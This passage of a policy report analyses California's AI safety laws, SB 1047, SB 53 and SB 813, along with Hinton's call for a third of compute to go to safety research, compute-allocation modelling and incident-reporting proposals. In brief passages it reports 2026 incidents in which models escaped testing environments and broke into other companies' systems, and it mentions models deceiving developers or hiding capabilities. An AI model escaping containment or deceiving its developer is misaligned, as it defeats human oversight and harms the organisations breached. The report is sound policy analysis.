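When he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked a group of experts to help develop an alternative. Li, who had offered in her article to work with Wiener, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* appeared in June 2025. It recommended an approach called "trust but verify", in which companies manage their own risks but disclose what they are doing, and outsiders can check it. The experts considered compute the most attractive of the available cost measures for setting thresholds, but advised legislators to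 combine it with other measures.

Wiener then rewrote another bill, SB 53, around the group's recommendations, as his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill had lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

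| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to those with revenue over $500 million |
| Testing | Mandatory before release or internal use; no release if an unreasonable risk remains | Developers publish their approach and summaries of their risk assessments; no ban on release |
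| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down every copy they control | No requirement |
| Audits | Independent audit every year | No requirement; developers disclose any use of outside evaluators |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; attorney general can seek damages | No new liability for harm |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, if the violation causes harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation |
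| Whistleblowers | Protects employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Protects employees who work on serious safety risks |

SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 on nearly every point compared. It hardly has the "real teeth" Hinton asked for, since a $1 million fine does not threaten a company with revenue above $500 million. Its one stricter provision lets the attorney general fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework even if nobody has been harmed, which SB 1047 would not have allowed.

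In signing SB 53, Newsom also accepted the 10^26 compute threshold he had criticised a year before. Most of the law's duties also depend on a revenue test, which narrows it further. A state department must recommend updates to the definitions each year, but they take effect only if the legislature enacts them. Models that would have fallen below SB 1047's compute threshold in 2026 can therefore fall below SB 53's too.

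### SB 53 in its first year

The law took effect in January 2026. The next month the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the group had misread the framework.

The break-ins of July 2026 exposed a larger gap in SB 53. Constantin reported that OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face voluntarily, since nothing in the law required it to. SB 53 treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its own developer only if it materially increases catastrophic risk, so the theft of a database may not meet either condition.

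In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor these models for conduct that could defeat another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI had previously wanted the federal government to make the rules, but it was now asking for stricter state ones. Its definition of a serious incident was narrow, however, and matched the incident that had just embarrassed it.

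SB 53 has influenced other states more than SB 1047 did. The laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Singer and colleagues defend this as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to more detailed rules. But as the events of July show, a reporting law produces little evidence if its definitions exclude the incidents that happen.

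Newsom has since moved well beyond SB 53. In September 2026 he ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws, and on 18 November his office published the results in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It proposes that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards, and that independent testers check models throughout training, development and deployment. Under the proposals, the state could also cap recursive self-improvement and order an emergency shutdown. SB 1047 would have given officials no comparable emergency power.

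Newsom's office justified the change by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped testing environments. This fits his 2024 demand for evidence, but the audits and incident reports required by the bill he vetoed might have supplied some of it sooner. The proposals still need legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on that legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

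## Hinton's demand that governments make companies do safety research

On 28 July 2026 Hinton told a conference of state legislators in Chicago that SB 1047 had only "tiny little teeth", and he questioned the veto. That made it a modest bill by the standard he had set when Wiener introduced it. *Geoffrey Hinton Warns State Lawmakers Not to Buy Big Tech's Anti-Regulation Pitch* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a packed ballroom and some applause when Hinton defended regulation. *Delaware lawmakers mull state response to AI at national legislator conference* (Delaware Public Media, 2026) reports that Eric Buckson, a Republican state senator from Delaware, found the talk frightening but did not know how states could legislate against AI failures.

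Since 2024, Hinton's main proposal has been that governments should force AI companies to do much more safety research. SB 1047 would not have done that, because a company could have met the bill's testing and precaution requirements without spending anything on better safety methods. Testing can show that a model will help someone make a pathogen, but research is needed to learn how to train a model that reliably refuses, or how to tell whether a model is hiding what it can do.

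### How the demand developed

The one-third figure originally referred to spending. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to give at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use, so that safety funding would be "comparable" to funding for capabilities. The broad list of qualifying work included making models behave predictably in new situations and reducing bias, which companies do partly to improve their products. *Science* published the paper in May 2024. It proposed many legal duties for developers, but not a law fixing the share of research spending.

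By June 2024, Hinton thought companies should use 20 to 30 percent of their computing resources to study how a more intelligent AI might escape human control, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. He thought no company was close to using that much.

After winning the Nobel Prize that October, Hinton urged many of the best young researchers to work on safety, and he wanted governments to force large companies to give them the computing facilities they needed. This differs from a quota for a company's own staff, because outsiders could do the research. In December he said on BBC radio that only government regulation could make the big companies do more safety research.

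In an April 2025 interview, described in CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, Hinton asked for "like a third" of companies' computing power for safety research. This was slightly more than he had asked for the previous June. He gave no calculation for the figure, so it is best read as a demand for a very large increase.

### A third of what?

A third of a company's budget, a third of its researchers and a third of its computing power are very different amounts. A hypothetical company spends $12 billion a year on computing, $9 billion for research and $3 billion to serve customers. It also spends $3 billion on 3,000 researchers, so its research budget, including computing, is $12 billion.

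| Requirement | Yearly cost | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the research budget | $4 billion | Spend it on any mix of salaries and computing |
| A third of research staff | $1 billion | Assign 1,000 people to safety |
| A third of research compute | $3 billion | Take computing from capability research |
| A third of all compute | $4 billion | Take computing from capability research, customers or both |

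If this company moved 1,000 researchers to safety but gave them only 6 percent of its research computing, it would spend about $1.5 billion on safety, or 13 percent of its research budget. It could still truthfully announce that a third of its researchers worked on safety. What Hinton told CBS is most naturally read as meaning a third of all compute. Reaching that share without reducing the computing that serves customers would take 44 percent of the research computing.

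### Why companies would spend too little

Hinton attributes companies' underspending on safety research mostly to motive. He told Fortune in August 2025 that short-term profits drive company owners and that researchers concentrate on the problem in front of them (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*). But even well-meaning companies would have reason to spend too little on it.

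The competitive pressure that Bengio described for testing also applies to safety research, because a company that moves chips to it has fewer for building its next product. The 2023 paper said that without better safety methods, developers must either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind competitors willing to take that risk.

A company's safety findings also help its rivals. Suppose a new method for detecting deception costs $100 million to develop and would save each of five companies $40 million in expected losses. The method would save them $200 million in total, but no company would pay for it alone. If a law made each contribute $20 million, each would gain $20 million on net. People outside the companies would also be safer, a benefit that the companies' accounts don't include.

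If this argument is right, companies will do some safety research, but too little. They have good reason to prevent failures that annoy customers or embarrass the company, but much less reason to study a loss of control that may be years away. The argument also depends on companies sharing what they learn, so a spending rule would work better if companies also had to publish their findings, except where publication would be dangerous.

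A safety research requirement is weaker across borders, because an American law could not easily bind a Chinese company training models at home. Buckson worried that too much regulation would put the United States behind. How much a safety quota would slow American companies depends on where they get the computing power for it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can take it either from customers or from capability research. If the company takes it from customers, they get less service, but every new capability arrives on the original date. A government worried about China could therefore require more safety research without delaying new capabilities, as long as the computing power came from customers.

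### How much would more computing help?

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, starts with a company that gives 50 percent of its computing to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. He draws on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which such a company has a 75 percent chance of losing control of its AI. Raising the safety share to about 15 percent by taking computing from customers cuts that chance to roughly 58 percent. Doing more of the safety work early cuts it to 51 percent, because knowledge gained early reduces the risk at every later stage.

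These are consequences of assumptions, and nobody knows the real probabilities. The more useful part of the model is its treatment of diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of what a company learns about safety needs no dedicated computing, for example what it learns from watching models in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of computing. If that share is *s* and the starting share is 5 percent, the speed of learning relative to the start is

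0.5 + 0.5 × √(*s* / 5%).

Doubling the share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Raising it to a third, nearly seven times the starting share, speeds up learning by about 80 percent. That gain could be well worth having if the danger is as great as Hinton thinks, but it is much smaller than the increase in spending.

Hinton's own paper gives another reason to doubt that computing power is the right measure. It argues that safety problems, unlike capability, cannot be solved "by simply using more computing power to train bigger models", and that some may need breakthroughs. But some research does need a great deal of computing power, such as repeating a training run many times to see when a model starts to deceive. The 2023 version of the demand is better because a budget share would let companies choose between spending on people and spending on chips.

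### Could a government enforce it?

Hinton has not proposed a way to enforce this demand, and the hardest part would be deciding what counts as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do harm and easier to sell. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, might expose a hidden goal or suggest a more efficient design. Gan found that a regulator in his model loses little by not knowing how productive safety research is, but much more by not knowing whether the research also advances capability. In his main case, a rule chosen without knowing this could leave the risk of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than an informed rule would.

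A quota would also tempt companies to relabel existing work as safety research. OpenAI said in August 2026 that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to its computing needs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If a company adds 20 units of monitoring to 100 units of other work, monitoring makes up a sixth of the total. The company would be halfway to Hinton's third without running any experiments. Monitoring is valuable, but it applies existing methods, so a law would have to count it separately from research.

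Governments already handle a similar problem with tax credits for research and development. Companies stretch the definition of research and tax authorities challenge them, but governments still offer the credits. A safety quota could start with a narrow list of qualifying work and require companies to publish their results, since outsiders can judge a published experiment more easily than a budget item.

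Outside checks remain weak. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got unusually deep access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The assessors could state their main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This worry is reasonable, and it would arise just as often in an audit of safety spending. A government inspector with a duty of confidentiality could see the evidence, though the public would have to trust the inspector.

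Outside evaluators are gaining more access to AI companies. In November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company began letting METR and three other organisations assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Anthropic plans something similar and wants its outside evaluators to track how it divides its computing power, which is close to what a quota for safety research would require. Either company could still withdraw the access it offers.

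Others have begun to supply the details that Hinton left out. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests that the government require companies to devote set percentages of their computing to outside customers and to safety research, preferably done in the open. Companies could use the rest to improve capabilities. Raising the two percentages would slow the frontier, and capability research would stop if they totaled 100. The Washington think tank IFP prefers a conditional rule. Regulators would set risk thresholds for automated AI research and push a company to move resources into safety or wider use of existing AI only if it crossed one. This avoids burdening companies before it is necessary, but it relies on someone noticing in time that a company has crossed the threshold. Research also takes time, so a company that starts only at the threshold may not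 have results when it needs them.

One of the best arguments for compulsory research comes from an opponent of SB 1047. Lofgren objected that the science of testing for catastrophic risk was too immature to write into law. If she was right, someone has to improve it, and a research requirement would make companies fund that work without lawmakers first having to decide which test results are acceptable.

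### What companies spend

The best-known promise shows how these percentages can mislead. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years, to controlling AI much smarter than humans. The pledge covered a fixed amount of computing rather than a share of future capacity, so if OpenAI's capacity grew tenfold, it could meet the pledge with 2 percent of the total.

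OpenAI closed the team responsible less than a year later, in May 2024, after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI never delivered the promised amount and repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. This is the strongest evidence for Hinton's view that voluntary promises will not produce the research.

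In 2025, CBS News asked the AI companies how much computing they used for safety research and wrote, "None of them gave a number." Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, later gave figures on how the company allocates computing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's computing for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July; a third would be more than five times as much.

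The 6 percent is a share of Anthropic's research computing only. Financial filings that Gan cites show that at least 73 percent of the company's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, including research, internal use and free users. If research took about 70 percent, safety research used roughly 4 percent of all Anthropic's computing. The 6 percent figure also covers a single week, and staff sorted the work into categories as best they could, since the company normally manages its computing as one pool and does not track it by task.

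Anthropic warned against reading the number as a measure of its whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs much less computing than training a frontier model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The company also says it has delayed releases so that safety measures could keep up, which a research share would not measure. Both points are fair, but Anthropic presents itself as unusually concerned with safety, and its figure is far below even the 20 percent Hinton suggested in 2024. Estimates for OpenAI do not separate safety from other research, but they put all research and development at about three quarters of its computing spending in 2024 and about half in 2025.

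The federal government has not tried to close the gap. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that commits them to monitor their models and have independent auditors assess their controls. Gan notes that the accord does not set an amount of computing for safety research.

### Test results, approval and an international register

In July 2026 Hinton also asked that companies be required to report safety test results to governments before releasing a model. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep detailed records of their tests, but not to send the results to the state before release. Hinton's proposal is modest, since a government would need some other power to act on alarming results, but it would at least let officials learn about a danger before the public does.

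On 16 September Hinton took his concerns to Congress at a private briefing that Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, convened for senators of both parties. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the other invited speakers as Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack.

Three weeks later, on 6 October, Hinton asked for something much stricter on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*. He said companies should have to prove that an AI system is safe before releasing it, as drug companies must with a new medicine. SB 1047 let the developer judge whether its system was safe, whereas under drug-style approval a regulator decides, and a company with inconclusive evidence has to wait.

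The 2023 paper describes in more detail how this might work. Developers would write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will not cross certain limits. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already do this. Regulators would set the limits, have experts and auditors examine the case, run their own tests and hold the company liable if its claims proved false. For exceptionally capable systems, the paper also recommends that governments be ready to license development and halt it if necessary.

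Drugs are easier to judge than general-purpose models. A trial tests a medicine at a known dose for a particular illness, while people use a model for millions of tasks and connect it to new tools after release. The paper acknowledges that tests can reveal dangerous capabilities but cannot reliably rule them out, so a strict demand for proof might block every advanced model. It argues that the burden would vary with the danger, that a developer can easily show that a weak model could not help make a weapon, and that regulators could leave wide safety margins for stronger ones. That seems workable for modest systems, but for the most capable ones it might amount to a ban until the science improves. Hinton may not object to that, since in October 2025 he signed a letter calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intelligence (BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio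 and Geoffrey Hinton join global call to ban superintelligence development*).

Approval before release would also have missed the incidents of July 2026, because the models broke into other companies' systems during testing. In an open letter of 13 October, Hinton and more than 400 other scientists called for an international body to standardise how developers contain models during tests and to keep a record of failures, as BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) reports. Developers would report every security incident in which containment failed, and the reports would eventually become public. Airlines and their regulators learn from accidents in much the same way.

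This would cover cases that SB 53 leaves out, because developers would have to report failures even if nobody was killed or injured. But an international body depends on governments to make companies report, and companies have a reason to understate their failures. In September 2024, Hinton supported a broader proposal in a statement agreed at a meeting of scientists in Venice. According to Fortune (2024), the statement proposed national authorities to respond to AI incidents and, in the long term, a new international body. The 2026 letter's proposal is narrower and may be easier to achieve. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested an international board whose work would include incident reporting.

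### The two versions of SB 813

Hinton has also supported a much gentler bill, SB 813. He and 20 other experts wrote to California lawmakers in support of it on 17 April 2025, about a week before CBS published his call for a third of computing power to go to safety research. Fathom (2025), a nonprofit that promoted the bill, published the letter. All four professors who signed the August 2024 letter for SB 1047 also signed this one.

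The bill they endorsed would have created "multi-stakeholder regulatory organizations", private bodies in which experts, civil society and industry would write safety standards and assess developers against them. California's attorney general would have accredited these bodies. The signers thought such bodies could keep up with the technology better than a traditional agency. Developers' participation would have been "entirely voluntary", and those who joined would have received some legal protection.

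This is hard to reconcile with Hinton's distrust of voluntary commitments, though legal protection would have given companies an incentive to join that a mere promise doesn't provide. Private bodies might compete for members by setting easier standards. A company could then gain protection from lawsuits by taking precautions that did little, and people it harmed would find it harder to recover their losses.

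Newsom signed a revised version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The Government Operations Agency, rather than the attorney general, will designate "independent verification organizations" with the expertise to assess AI systems. Their new name reflects a narrower job, which emphasizes checking systems rather than writing the rules for them. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

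Neither version specifies how much a company must spend on safety research. The signed law prepares for outside assessment, but the agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for the organisations that would do it. Illinois's law, by contrast, requires yearly audits.
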